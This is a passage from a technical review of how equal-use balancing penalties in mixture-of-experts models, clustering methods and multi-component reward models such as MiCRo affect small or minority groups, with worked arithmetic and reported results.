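Without the penalty, routing did not collapse. Training began with 16 equal shares and concentrated routing on about as many experts as there were groups. Leaving the shares free therefore need not cause collapse, at least when the inputs identify the groups this clearly.

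Raising the penalty's strength from 0 to 0.1 invented groups without changing the success rate, so a developer who watched only that rate would not have noticed. At 0.1, the effective number of experts was 5.4, and this number never exceeds the number of experts in use. The skewed data contain only five groups of appreciable size, so at least one surplus expert must have carried substantial weight.

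At 0.4 and above, most runs failed, including runs on groups of equal size. Equal size helps little here because the penalty pushes each expert towards a share of 1/16, while each group's share is 1/6.

The model could still have fitted the data well while using its experts almost equally. In the skewed data, it could give the five main groups 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 experts, in order of size. Each of the 16 experts would then have a share between 5.6 and 7.4 per cent, and the penalty at full strength would be about 0.003, compared with about 0.017 for the best arrangement of this kind with equal groups. In the worked example, four components nearly satisfied the penalty in the same way. The failed runs did not find such a solution within 10,000 steps, so the penalty seems to have interfered with the search. Candocia and colleagues limit their conclusion to runs of that length, and longer runs might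 do better.

The experiment gives some evidence about minorities. In the skewed data, a run that left the 7 per cent group without an expert could not have succeeded, because the clusters are so far apart that the error would greatly exceed 0.02 nats. Of the 20 runs without a penalty, the 17 that succeeded must therefore have represented that group. The experiment cannot test whether the group with a share of one in a million is recovered, since 10,000 examples contain on average 0.01 members of it. Candocia and colleagues report how many penalised runs failed but not which groups those runs missed.

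Small groups are also a reason to start with more experts than groups. Each expert in the experiment starts at a randomly drawn input, so the chance that $n$ experts all start outside a group with share $p$ is $(1-p)^n$. For the 7 per cent group and 16 experts, this is 29 per cent, and reducing it to 1 per cent would take about 60 experts. In a separate test with up to 50 groups, Candocia and colleagues found that runs with about as many experts as groups usually failed, and that success became common with about $m \log m$ experts for $m$ groups.

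Training can succeed despite a poor start. With six equal groups, 16 random starting points cover all six only about 70 per cent of the time, yet all 20 runs without a penalty succeeded. In some runs, experts must have moved into groups where none had started.

Spare experts are useful during training, but whether a developer can remove them afterwards depends on the penalty. Candocia and colleagues kept only the $k$ experts with the largest weights, rescaled those weights and measured the error again without retraining. Models trained without a penalty reached their best accuracy once $k$ was close to the true number of groups, while models trained with a strong penalty needed nearly all 16 experts.

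This pruning result does not show that the 16 balanced experts had learned 16 different things. In the near-equal arrangement for the skewed data, the seven experts with the largest weights are the single expert for the smallest main group and the six copies for the largest. Keeping only those seven would delete every expert for the other three groups. When copies share a group's weight, an expert's weight no longer indicates whether it is redundant, so finding the copies requires comparing the experts' predictions.

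Fitting a reward model would be harder than fitting this synthetic data, where the experts are linear, the noise has a known size, and the researchers designed the inputs to reveal the group. When two people disagree about the same pair of responses, the router receives the same input for both and cannot separate them unless it also receives information about the person.

### Balancing over small batches, large batches and biases

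Candocia and colleagues averaged use over the whole dataset. Language models are too large for that, so their designers average over a batch, whose size and make-up matter. In each training step, the system divides a global batch into micro-batches small enough for one processor. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), early mixture-of-experts models such as OpenMoE applied the balancing loss within each micro-batch. The tokens in a micro-batch often come from the same subject, so the loss pushes the router to spread a micro-batch of mathematics over all the experts, which prevents any of them from specialising in mathematics.

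If a model has two experts and each micro-batch contains only one of two equally common subjects, a router that sends each subject to its own expert scores 2 on the product penalty in every micro-batch. This is the worst possible score, and a collapsed router, which sends everything to one expert, gets the same. Over a global batch with equal amounts of both subjects, the specialised router scores 1, the best possible, while the collapsed router still scores 2.

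The developers of Alibaba's Qwen3 language models therefore balance expert use over the global batch. Li notes that the largest of these models has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. It has no always-active shared expert, so the abilities that most tokens need must form among the experts that the router selects.

Xu and colleagues found clear specialisation in Qwen3-VL-30B, a related model that also accepts images. They compared how often the router selected each expert for school mathematics problems and for general instructions. This model also uses eight of 128 experts per token, so under uniform routing each expert would handle 6.25 per cent of tokens. They labelled an expert a mathematics expert if the router selected it at least 30 percentage points more often for mathematics tokens than for general-instruction tokens. Most of these experts were in the middle layers.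 In tests on three models, raising the routing scores of experts for the relevant subject improved results on complex visual reasoning tasks by up to 3.17 per cent, which suggests that the specialisation affects performance.

Global-batch balancing lets an expert serve one subject at a time, but it still penalises unequal shares overall. If one subject makes up 90 per cent of the tokens and the other 10 per cent, a router that separates them correctly has a product penalty of $2 \times (0.9^2 + 0.1^2) = 1.64$, and averaging over a larger batch does not reduce it.

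The remaining pressure does less harm in large language models because they have many experts. If each of the 128 experts in a layer handles 6.25 per cent of the tokens, a subject needs just over 3 per cent of the tokens to make up more than half of one expert's tokens. In the worked example, with two equal-sized components, the threshold is 25 per cent. Successful specialisation in a language model is therefore weak evidence that a reward model with two or four components can balance them safely.

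In reward models too, if each batch contains comparisons from only one annotator or recruitment site, an average-use penalty pushes the router to spread those comparisons over every component. Mixing annotators within each batch avoids this, but the penalty still favors equal use overall.

Bias-based balancing, as in DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-VL, removes the penalty from the training loss. The system instead adds a number $b_k$ to expert $k$'s score when it selects experts. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* gives the update after each batch as

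$$b_k \leftarrow b_k + u\,\operatorname{sign}(\bar n - n_k).$$

Here $u$ is a small step, $n_k$ is the number of tokens that expert $k$ received and $\bar n$ is the average over all experts. The update lowers the bias of overused experts and raises that of underused ones. Because the balancing adds no gradient, the router and the experts learn only from the prediction task. Xu and colleagues say this gives experts the most freedom to specialise.

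The biases still push toward equal use, as Candocia and colleagues point out, and they can push harder than a penalty. A large enough loss of fit can outweigh an average-use penalty, but a bias keeps growing as long as its expert's use is below average, however much the fit worsens. Over a long run, the biases therefore act more like an equal-size constraint than a weak penalty. Suppose two experts correctly handle 90 and 10 per cent of the tokens, and the larger expert's score leads by 3 on every majority token. With $u = 0.001$, the difference between the biases grows by 0.002 per batch and cancels that lead after 1,500 batches, unless training widens the lead in the meantime.

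More freedom to specialise did not improve results in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*. In a model with 746 million parameters, the usual balancing loss gave an average accuracy of 54.0 per cent over seven tasks, against 50.8 and 50.6 per cent for two versions of bias-based balancing. In a model with 10.3 billion parameters, the usual loss gave 66.3 per cent, against 64.3 per cent for bias-based balancing. These are overall averages, so they do not show whether either method served rare kinds of text better.

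The paper mainly argues that equal traffic does not make experts equally competent. Its method keeps the ordinary balancing loss but gives more training weight to experts associated with a large share of the prediction loss. This raised the larger model's average to 67.7 per cent. When the researchers forced tokens to middle-ranked experts, the increase in loss was 4.3 per cent smaller than under standard training.

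This method can disadvantage a small group because it totals each expert's loss over the batch instead of averaging it per token. Other things being equal, an expert with 5 per cent of the tokens would need 19 times the loss per token to get as much weight as an expert with the other 95 per cent. A component that predicts a minority badly could therefore receive little extra training.

Balancing can also make individual routing decisions less certain. Hua and colleagues argue that the usual balancing loss moves tokens from busy experts to idle ones until many sit near the boundary between two experts, where a small change in the input can change which expert is chosen. They support this with a diagram and routing patterns for a single input sequence, so they explain the effect more than they measure it. Their alternative groups tokens by similarity and routes by group, without using the prediction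 loss. In a reward model, that would separate different kinds of prompt but not two people who disagree about the same prompt.

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Mixer*, report a similar problem at a scale closer to that of a reward model, with small trainable modules added to an existing language model. They found that the balancing loss made the router use all modules equally, regardless of the input's meaning. They add an entropy term intended to make each routing decision sharper while keeping average use balanced. Wang and colleagues' reward model has the same two aims.

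### When a penalty prefers the wrong split

Babkin and Bakhteev (2026), in *Structure Aware Neural Architecture Search for Mixture of Experts*, measured how strong a balancing penalty must be before it favours the wrong groups. They mixed equal numbers of images from two sources, everyday objects and house numbers, and sorted them into 30 clusters by content. Objects dominated 19 clusters and house numbers the other 11. The task was to assign the clusters to two experts, and the natural solution gives each source its own expert.

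The researchers trained experts under this 19/11 split and under two equal splits that mixed the sources. In the table, the average loss and the penalty are per training image:

| Split of the clusters | Loss of each expert | Average loss | Penalty at strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By source, 19/11 | 2.73 and 0.51 | 1.64 | 1.07 |
| Equal, found by a search | 1.91 and 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| Equal, random | 1.77 and 2.15 | 1.96 | 1.00 |

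The split by source has an average loss 0.268 lower than the better of the equal splits, but its penalty is 0.071 higher for each unit of penalty strength. Its total is therefore lower only while the strength is below 0.268/0.071, or about 3.77. Above that value, the total is lower when each expert handles a mixture of both sources.

A 19/11 split is only mildly unequal, at 63 to 37 per cent. For a 90/10 split with the same advantage in fit, the difference in the penalty would be 0.64 instead of 0.071, and the equal split would score better on the objective once the penalty strength passed about 0.42. The advantage in fit would probably be smaller too, because separating out a smaller group improves fewer predictions.

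The wrong split can also look better to a developer than the correct one. In the equal split found by the search, both experts have the same number of clusters and almost the same loss. In the correct split, one expert has five times the loss of the other, because telling a hundred kinds of object apart is harder than reading digits. Similar use and accuracy across components is therefore not evidence that the components match the real groups.

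The penalty conflicts with the correct split in this experiment because it counts clusters rather than images. The two sources supplied equal numbers of images, so a penalty that counted images would barely penalise the correct split, as Babkin and Bakhteev point out. Similarly, in a reward model that routes by person, counting users rather than comparisons could change which solution the penalty favours.

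Babkin and Bakhteev needed the balancing penalty only for a simplified version of their method. To save computation, the method predicts how well an expert would perform instead of training every candidate. The simplified version predicted one average loss for each expert. The expert with the lowest average is then the best choice for every cluster, so the objective itself favours collapse. With a penalty of strength 1, this version assigned 92 per cent of the clusters to the correct source and reached a test accuracy of 62.0 per cent.

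The full version predicts each expert's loss on each cluster separately, so the best predicted expert can differ between clusters. Without a penalty, it did not collapse in any of five runs. It assigned 95 per cent of the clusters correctly, and its accuracy was 64.0 per cent. The simplified version collapsed because it lacked information about which expert suited which data. The penalty prevented the collapse but could not supply that information. A reward model that cannot link a person's choices also lacks information about which component suits whom, and balancing its components would not supply it.

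Removing the penalty does not guarantee that a model finds the true groups. Babkin and Bakhteev also applied the full version to forecasting data from four domains of similar difficulty: electricity demand, air quality, weather and tourism. Its groups matched the true domains for only 45 per cent of clusters, compared with 40 per cent for a random split. In all five runs, the groups it found did at least as well on the search objective as the true domains, so the objective did not favour the true ones. On held-out data, however, experts assigned to the true domains had a lower loss, 0.79 compared with 0.88.

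## Balanced clustering when the true classes are unequal

Image clustering shows more directly what happens to small groups. The images come with labels that the model does not see during training, so researchers know the size of each class and can check afterwards whether the rare classes have their own clusters. None of this work concerns reward models, but it uses several of the same balancing terms.

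### Why clustering needs a guard against collapse

Self-supervised learning trains a network on unlabelled data. A typical method makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and trains the network to give both copies the same embedding, a list of numbers that describes the image. A network can meet this goal perfectly without learning anything by giving every image the same embedding. In deep clustering, the network repeatedly sorts images into $K$ clusters and trains on its own assignments as if they were true labels. This method has the same weakness, because every prediction is correct if all the images are in one cluster.

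The case for a guard against collapse is therefore stronger in clustering than in reward models. A reward model has to predict choices people made, so merging groups that disagree usually makes its predictions worse. In clustering, the collapsed solution gets the best possible score unless the designer adds something to penalize it.

The usual guard against collapse is to spread the images evenly over the clusters. Designers rarely know the class sizes in advance, and an even spread is as far from collapse as possible. It also suits ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs whose 1,000 classes are nearly equal in size. In *P2OT*, Zhang, Ren and He (2024) name four deep clustering methods that add an entropy term on cluster sizes, which is an average-use penalty. The method in *Information theoretic underpinning of self-supervised learning by clustering* (2026) also encourages an even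 spread. It divides each cluster's score by its current share, which pulls images into nearly empty clusters.

### The size bias of k-means

Some clustering methods favour equal sizes even without a guard. The best known is k-means, which places $K$ centres so as to minimise the total squared distance from each item to its nearest centre. For two clusters with shares $p$ and $1-p$, whose centres are a distance $d$ apart, this is the same as maximising

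$$p(1-p)\,d^2.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an equal split and 0.09 for a 90/10 split. An equal split therefore scores better than the true 90/10 split if its centres are more than 0.6 times as far apart as those of the true groups.

Suppose the items also vary in a way unrelated to the groups, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Cutting the population in half along that direction scores 0.64. Separating two equal groups scores higher if their centres are at least 1.6 apart, but for a 90/10 split the centres have to be at least 2.7 apart. At distances between 1.6 and 2.7, k-means would separate the groups if they were equal in size, but makes the irrelevant cut if they are split 90/10.

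Researchers call this tendency the uniform effect. *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) reports that it is stronger in fuzzy k-means, which lets an item belong partly to several clusters. *Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023), a paper on speech recognition, describes how the centre of a small cluster gradually moves into a large one, and the model then represents the small group's items badly. In the worked example, majority users who move into the minority's component have the same effect.

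Some balance can still help k-means. *Consistency and inconsistency in k-means clustering* (2025) studies whether the fitted clusters approach the best clusters for the whole population as data accumulate, and obtains positive results by imposing a balance constraint. It measures balance by the share of the smallest cluster. The minimum share can be set far below $1/K$, so such a constraint need not make the clusters equal in size.

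### The uniform prior in self-supervised learning

Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, showed that several popular methods share this bias, including some that never compute a cluster. They related four methods to k-means:

- SwAV imposes an equal-size constraint, so it is k-means with fixed cluster sizes.
- MSN assigns images to clusters by degrees and rewards high entropy in the average assignment, which is an average-use penalty.
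- VICReg has no clusters. It pulls copies of the same image together and pushes the dimensions of the embedding to vary without being correlated.
- SimCLR pushes each image away from the others in its batch. It matches VICReg under some further conditions, and the link to k-means then applies to it too.

The step from VICReg to k-means uses the fact that the sum of squared distances from a cluster's members to their centre equals the sum of squared distances between all pairs of members, divided by twice the cluster's size. A loss that pulls pairs together can therefore act like k-means without containing any centres. Assran and colleagues prove that when this pull has much more weight than the other term, VICReg's loss becomes the k-means loss plus a term that keeps the centres at right angles to each other.

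They then tested how much the bias matters. In one condition, every training batch contained equal numbers of images from 960 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In the other, each batch contained images from only eight classes for SimCLR, or two for MSN and VICReg. Each image had the same overall chance of selection in both conditions, so only the make-up of the batches differed. The table shows how many percentage points performance changed when batches had few classes. MAE and data2vec are self-supervised methods without this kind of guard.

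| Method | Guard | ImageNet classes | Species in iNaturalist 2018 | Distance to objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Yes | −11.2 | −8.0 | +0.9 |
| MSN | Yes | −17.7 | −15.1 | +1.9 |
| VICReg | Yes | −17.7 | −17.3 | +0.7 |
| data2vec | No | −0.8 | +0.3 | −1.5 |
| MAE | No | −0.1 | +1.4 | 0.0 |

The guarded methods got much worse at recognising what a picture shows, but slightly better at judging how far away objects are. Assran and colleagues conclude that the models had switched to lower-level features. They generated images from MSN's cluster centres and found that centres trained on ordinary batches tended to match object classes, while those trained on two-class batches matched shapes, poses or textures. An even spread would favour such features when a batch holds only two kinds of object, because sorting by object fills only two clusters, while pose and texture vary within each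 kind and can fill many.

The experiment is mainly evidence about batches, because it reproduces the problem of balancing over small batches of similar text in language models without making any class rarer overall. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) reports a test in which some classes are rarer overall. SimCLR scored 20.82 after training on 115,846 images with equal classes, and 13.65 after training on the same number with very unequal classes. Some of that gap comes from the unequal set having fewer examples of the rare classes to learn from, rather than from the guard.

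A smaller experiment by Assran and colleagues comes closer to isolating the guard's effect. They put a handwritten digit in the corner of each photograph. The ten kinds of photograph were equally common, but the digits followed a power law, with the most common appearing on about 20 per cent of images and the rarest on about 6 per cent. With a guard that favoured equal clusters, the network discarded the digits, common and rare alike, and the images it treated as most similar showed different digits. With a guard set to the digits' true distribution, it kept them. The evidence is a few example images rather than an accuracy score, but it suggests that even a threefold difference in frequency can matter when another feature is more evenly distributed.

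### Replacing the equal target

If equal shares are the wrong target, designers can choose another one. Assran and colleagues replaced MSN's entropy term with

$$\lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar\pi_k \log \frac{\bar\pi_k}{q_k}, \qquad q_k \propto \frac{1}{k^{\tau}},$$

where $\bar\pi_k$ is the average share of cluster $k$ and $q_k$ is its target share. Setting $\tau = 0$ makes the targets equal, and the formula is then the penalty that Candocia and colleagues used on their synthetic groups. A larger $\tau$ makes the targets more unequal. The designer has to choose how unequal the clusters should be, but not which images belong in the small ones.

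They trained this version on iNaturalist 2018, about 430,000 photographs of 8,142 species, some far more common than others. Accuracy at identifying species was 29.1 per cent with equal targets, 30.1 per cent with a power law at $\tau = 0.25$, and 32.1 per cent with targets set to the true class sizes. The power law was a cautious choice because, with one cluster per species, it would make the largest cluster only 9.5 times the size of the smallest. In the 500-species subset that Zhang and colleagues use, the largest class is 111 times the size of the smallest.

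An unequal target did far more damage when it did not match the true class sizes. When Assran and colleagues trained on ImageNet, whose classes are nearly equal, the same power law reduced accuracy on iNaturalist species from 41.9 to 22.0 per cent. The two experiments used networks of different sizes, so the gain of 1 point and the loss of 19.9 are not strictly comparable. But they give little reason to use a power law by default when the true sizes are unknown.

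Weakening the penalty may do as well as changing its target. Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2024), in *On Partial Prototype Collapse in the DINO Family of Self-Supervised Methods*, compared the two on iNaturalist after tuning the strength of each. With a simple classifier on top of the frozen network, a weak penalty favouring equal cluster sizes gave 43.8 per cent accuracy, and a stronger one favouring power-law cluster sizes gave 41.8 per cent. When they trained the whole network further on the labels, the power-law penalty did better, with 64.2 per cent against 63.5.

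### Duplicate clusters

Govindarajan and colleagues also found that networks can satisfy an equal target without having equal clusters. They examined cluster centres in trained models and counted two as the same if they pointed in almost the same direction. One model started with 8,192 centres and ended with 875 distinct ones, and another went from 65,536 to 939. Centres with more copies tended to represent larger clusters. A large cluster with ten copies of its centre can look like ten clusters of ordinary size, which brings the shares closer to the target.

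In the worked example, extra components split the majority between them, which left the minority intact in the same way. But duplicates also use up capacity. On iNaturalist, two models with a uniform target ended with 1,380 and 1,804 distinct centres for 8,142 species, so many species must have shared a centre.

In one of these models, adding a term that pushes the centres apart raised the number of distinct centres from 1,804 to 7,895 and accuracy with a simple classifier from 50.1 to 51.1 per cent. In *Why Prototypes Collapse*, Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues (2025) later found the same duplication in more methods. They traced it to training the network and the centres on one shared loss, which the centres can reduce by becoming alike. They removed the duplicates by fitting the centres with a separate mixture model, using a form of EM.

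Removing duplicates did not reliably help rare classes. Arteaga and colleagues report that, for iNaturalist species with at most 20 training images, fitting the centres separately raised accuracy from 42.5 to 45.9 per cent in one method, CARP, but lowered it from 41.9 to 33.1 per cent in another, DINO. They attribute the drop to DINO's sensitivity to its settings. In both methods, accuracy on common species moved in the same direction by a similar amount, so fitting the centres separately affected the model's overall quality more than the balance between common and rare species.

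### Softening the size constraint

P2OT, the method of Zhang and colleagues, keeps the equal target but lets clusters depart from it at a price. The name stands for progressive partial optimal transport. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The network gives every image a probability for each of the $K$ clusters.
2. An optimiser chooses assignments that fit these probabilities, plus a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the divergence between the cluster sizes and equal sizes. It has to assign only a fraction of the total weight, so it can leave out images whose cluster is unclear.
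3. The network trains on the resulting assignments.

The fraction starts at about 10 per cent, passes 36 per cent halfway through training and ends at 100 per cent. Early in training the network's guesses are poor, and learning from all of them would reinforce its mistakes.

The penalty has a simple interpretation, apart from a small smoothing term that the optimiser adds. Suppose clusters A and B have shares $s_A$ and $s_B$, and the network gives an image probabilities $P_A$ and $P_B$. Moving the image from A to B lowers the total when

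$$\log\frac{P_A}{P_B} < \lambda \log\frac{s_A}{s_B}.$$

Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, so when one cluster is nine times as large as another, an image stays in the larger cluster only if the network assigns that cluster more than nine times the probability of the smaller one.

They tested each ingredient on three datasets, whose largest class was 100, 13 and 111 times the size of the smallest. The table gives clustering accuracy in per cent for the largest 30 per cent of classes ("common") and the smallest 30 per cent ("rare"):

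| Size constraint | Images used | CIFAR100 common / rare | ImageNet-R common / rare | iNaturalist, 500 species common / rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | All from the start | 35.0 / 18.7 | 24.4 / 10.7 | 27.1 / 16.4 |
| Hard | Gradual | 39.6 / 14.5 | 25.5 / 17.6 | 31.7 / 19.7 |
| Soft | All from the start | 43.4 / 19.6 | 27.7 / 14.6 | 32.2 / 18.3 |
| Soft | Gradual | 45.1 / 21.6 | 31.5 / 16.1 | 36.3 / 21.6 |

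With gradual inclusion, softening the constraint raised accuracy on common classes by 4.6 to 6.0 points across the three datasets. Rare classes gained 7.1 points on CIFAR100 and 1.9 on iNaturalist but lost 1.5 on ImageNet-R. Common classes probably benefit because a hard constraint splits each of them across several clusters, and this measure of accuracy credits each class with only one cluster. Even in the best version, accuracy on rare classes was about half to three fifths of that on common ones.

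Two other methods in the same paper failed in opposite ways. One replaced the equal sizes with an upper limit on each cluster. The limit was too loose to prevent collapse, so the method put images into a single cluster early in training. Its overall accuracy was 3.3 per cent on CIFAR100 and 1.0 per cent on ImageNet-R. The other, SPICE, was too rigid to allow small clusters because it picks an equal number of confident examples for every cluster. Rare classes do not have enough examples to fill their quota, so images from common classes take the remaining places. Its accuracy was 6.7 per cent on CIFAR100, compared with 38.2 per cent for P2OT.

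The choice of measure could have hidden the difference. On the unequal CIFAR100 training set, P2OT scored 36.9 and an older method scored 50.0 on the adjusted Rand index, which measures how accurately a method groups pairs of images. Zhang and colleagues found that the older method was biased toward common classes, which supply most of the pairs. On a test set with classes of equal size, P2OT scored 28.8 and the older method scored 21.7.

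### Newer guards and better estimates

Two papers on short-text clustering, *Reliable Pseudo-labeling via Optimal Transport with Attention for Short Text Clustering* (2025) and *Beyond Looking Up, Try Looking Around* (2026), also describe a hard equal-size constraint as unsuitable for imbalanced data. *IOCC* (Yin, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses an entropy term on cluster sizes, and the designer adjusts its strength to the dataset. On 11,109 news texts in 152 topics, the largest 143 times the size of the smallest, the method reached 87.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.5 for the best earlier method. *IOCC* also uses a few true labels, and its largest improvement came on a dataset with equal classes, so the adjustable term may not explain much of the gain.

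Other researchers have dropped the idea of equal clusters. The guard in *LeJEPA* (2025) pushes the embeddings as a whole toward a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. This also assumes a fixed shape for the data, because a population made of separate clumps is not Gaussian, whatever the sizes of the clumps. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that trained networks do not reach this target and argue that it is too strict. Their looser version improved final accuracy on ImageNet by 1.8 points. Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026), in *VISReg*, found that LeJEPA's guard barely pushes the embeddings once they have collapsed. They fix this by controlling the overall scale separately, and report more stable training on data with many rare classes.

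Some of the harm to rare classes comes from small batches rather than from the target. A class that makes up 1 per cent of the data averages less than one image in a batch of 64, so a guard computed on the batch has almost no information about it. Almpanakis and Kreshuk (2026), in *Dataset-Level Regularization for Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning*, instead compute the guard's targets from the whole dataset, twice per pass through it. They tested this on medical images after making some classes artificially rare. The share of rare-class images classified correctly was about 10 percentage points higher than with SimCLR, and 6 to 9 points higher than with a guard like LeJEPA's.

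They also measured a problem that the better estimate doesn't solve. The guard still weights each class in proportion to its number of images. As they made classes rarer, its push on the rare images moved further from the push that equal class weights would produce. A more accurate estimate makes the guard follow its formula, but the designer still has to choose the formula.

*Learning What the True Labels Would Teach* (2026) proposes making part of that choice from the data. Its method, PACIL, learns new classes from unlabelled images, starting from the predictions of a model that matches images to class names. Those predictions may be uneven because some classes are more common or because the model is biased towards certain names. PACIL first adjusts the predictions until every class has an equal share. It then re-estimates the classes from the images, without assuming any class is more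 common, and checks whether the same unevenness returns. If it does, PACIL keeps the uneven class sizes; otherwise, it uses the equal ones.

### From images to preferences

The mechanisms apply to reward models more readily than the numbers do. The average-use penalty in MSN and the equal-size constraint in SwAV have the same form when the items are people or comparisons. The size bias of k-means and the noise of small batches depend on arithmetic that holds for any kind of data, so a designer who sorts users with k-means will get that size bias too.

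One difference is that a photograph can show its class much more clearly than a single choice between two responses shows a person's group. A network may assign an image a probability a thousand times higher for one cluster than for another, and a softened constraint then leaves the image where it is. In the worked example, one component gives option 1 a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, so a single choice yields odds of nine to one. The ratio of the groups' sizes is also nine to one, which puts a majority user exactly on P2OT's threshold at $\lambda = 1$. Two such choices by the same person raise the odds to 81 to one, well above the threshold.

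Images also have known classes, and the image researchers relied on them. Assran and colleagues used the true class sizes to set their best target, Zhang and colleagues gave P2OT the true number of classes, and every comparison of common and rare classes needed labels. Preference data usually have no such labels. Demographic categories can't replace them, because preferences can differ within a category and match across categories. Without labels, a developer could not have seen that softening the constraint helped rare classes on CIFAR100 and hurt them on ImageNet-R.

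A check like PACIL's does not fill this gap when choices are anonymous. Suppose a developer gives equal shares to the components that predict 0.9 and 0.1, then re-estimates the shares from one choice per person. If the larger share is 76 per cent, that does not show that there is a real majority and a real minority, because a population in which everyone chooses option 1 with probability 0.82 would give the same result.

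## Three reward models trained with equal-use penalties

Three published systems train reward models with several components on preference data and push those components toward equal use. MiCRo and PRISM score chatbot responses, and PrefMoE scores the behaviour of simulated robots. All three use the penalty to prevent collapse, and none was designed to study small groups. Their papers still report some data relevant to small groups, such as how many training pairs came from each criterion and how accurate each component was on each criterion. A second research team also retrained MiCRo with and without its penalty and compared the results.

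### Criteria in place of people

Shen and colleagues trained MiCRo mainly on two datasets that cover several criteria for judging responses. HelpSteer2 contains human ratings of chatbot responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. RPR, short for Reasonable Preference Reversal, contains pairs of responses, each with a written criterion for choosing between them. Shen and colleagues used nine categories of criteria from RPR, including scientific rigour and humour.

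For each criterion, they took two responses to the same prompt, marked the better one as preferred and dropped ties. They then mixed the pairs from all criteria into one training set. If one answer is more correct than another but less verbose, the training set contains both orderings, even if one person gave all the ratings. The model's "subpopulations" are therefore criteria, not people.

With this construction, the size of every group is known. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness accounts for 28.6 per cent of the 23,482 training pairs, and complexity, the rarest criterion, accounts for 9.2 per cent. The effective number of criteria is 4.4 out of 5. In RPR, the nine shares lie between 9 and 14 per cent, and the effective number is 8.9. Both datasets are close to the equal shares that the penalty favours, and neither contains a very small group.

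Training has two stages. In the first, a small network uses the prompt to set the weights of the components, which are linear functions on top of a frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters. There are five components for HelpSteer2 and ten for RPR. This stage includes the per-input entropy penalty, with a strength of 0.5. The penalty's stated purpose is "to prevent any single model from dominating".

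In the second stage, the components stay fixed and the router learns from 50 labelled examples per criterion, with the criterion now written into the prompt. The router's target for each example is the current component weights, each multiplied by $e^{-\ell/\tau}$ and then rescaled so that they sum to one. Here $\ell$ is the component's loss on that example, and $\tau$ is 0.001 for HelpSteer2.

With $\tau$ this small, the second stage strongly favours unequal weights, counteracting the penalty. If two components start with equal weights and assign the observed choice probabilities of 0.60 and 0.59, the new target favours the first by about 20 million to one. The penalty therefore affects what the components learn but has little effect on the final routing. The second stage instead balances the data, using 50 examples for every criterion however common it is. A deployed system that collected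 examples from its users would get few from a small group.

On HelpSteer2, average accuracy was 78.3 per cent, compared with 76.3 for a single model. A static mixture, whose weights do not depend on the prompt, scored 76.0. The gain was uneven:

| Criterion | Share of training pairs | Single model | Static mixture | MiCRo | Best MiCRo component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 28.6% | 78.4 | 72.4 | 83.2 | 82.7 |
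| Correctness | 26.8% | 66.9 | 65.7 | 71.4 | 73.3 |
| Verbosity | 19.5% | 88.2 | 90.1 | 85.1 | 92.8 |
| Coherence | 15.8% | 69.1 | 67.9 | 75.4 | 74.7 |
| Complexity | 9.2% | 79.1 | 83.7 | 76.3 | 82.2 |

MiCRo did worse than the single model on verbosity and on complexity, the rarest criterion in training. The complexity scores of the single model and the static mixture both correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 129, which suggests that the test set had 129 pairs. If so, the gap between MiCRo and the single model on complexity is fewer than four pairs, which could easily be chance, and the gap between MiCRo and the static mixture is nearly ten pairs.

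Two of the five components predict complexity with 82 per cent accuracy and the other three with 71 to 73 per cent, so the final score lies between them. This does not look like an erased minority, because the first stage produced two components that can predict these choices. The second-stage router gave too much weight to the other three.

Complexity may have kept its components only because it tends to agree with verbosity. The same two components are the most accurate on both criteria, which together supply 29 per cent of the pairs. Complexity alone supplies slightly too few pairs to make up half of one component, even if an equal-size constraint put them all in the same one.

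### A large gain on RPR, and what it depends on

On RPR the average rose much further, from 65.9 per cent with a single model to 82.2 with MiCRo. Most of the gain comes from clarity, scientific rigour and factual accuracy, where the single model was right on only 47, 33 and 42 per cent of pairs, and MiCRo on 92, 81 and 86 per cent. These three criteria supply 30 per cent of the training pairs, while a larger group, made up of creativity, storytelling, linguistic creativity and humour, supplies 49 per cent. The single model seems to have learned the larger group's preferences and applied them to everything. Splitting the model recovered the smaller group's preferences but lowered accuracy on storytelling from 83.8 to 75.3 per cent and on creativity from 68.1 to 62.9.

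This is the best evidence from the three systems that components can protect a smaller group. But the group is 30 per cent of the data, the test prompts state the criterion, and the gain depends on a weak baseline. When trained on HelpSteer2, a single model scored 77.5 per cent on the same nine categories and MiCRo scored 81.3. When trained on preference-700K, a large general collection of comparisons, the single model scored 80.0 and MiCRo 81.1.

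The static mixture's score of 78.4 per cent on RPR is doubtful. All nine of its category scores are identical to those that Shen and colleagues list for a static mixture trained on HelpSteer2, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain over a single model came from letting the weights depend on the input.

A single reward function trained with the criterion in its prompt would be a stronger baseline. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained one with 7 billion parameters in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, the paper that introduced RPR, and it followed stated criteria better than GPT-4 Turbo. When users state what they want, one function can serve two people who disagree, because they give it different inputs. Components are more useful when users don't state what they want, a case that MiCRo's second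 stage doesn't test.

The ten RPR components also duplicate one another a good deal. Six are accurate on the creative criteria and mostly wrong on the factual ones, three are the reverse, and one does fairly well on most of both. Two of the factual components have identical scores on scientific rigour, user-friendliness and factual accuracy, and differ by at most 7.5 points on any other criterion. The scores suggest two broad groups with some variation within them, but someone counting the components in use would find ten kinds of preference.

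Shen and colleagues recommend removing components whose predictions are highly correlated. They varied the number of components and found that accuracy stabilized once there were enough. They did not vary the strength of the penalty.

### Retraining MiCRo without its penalty

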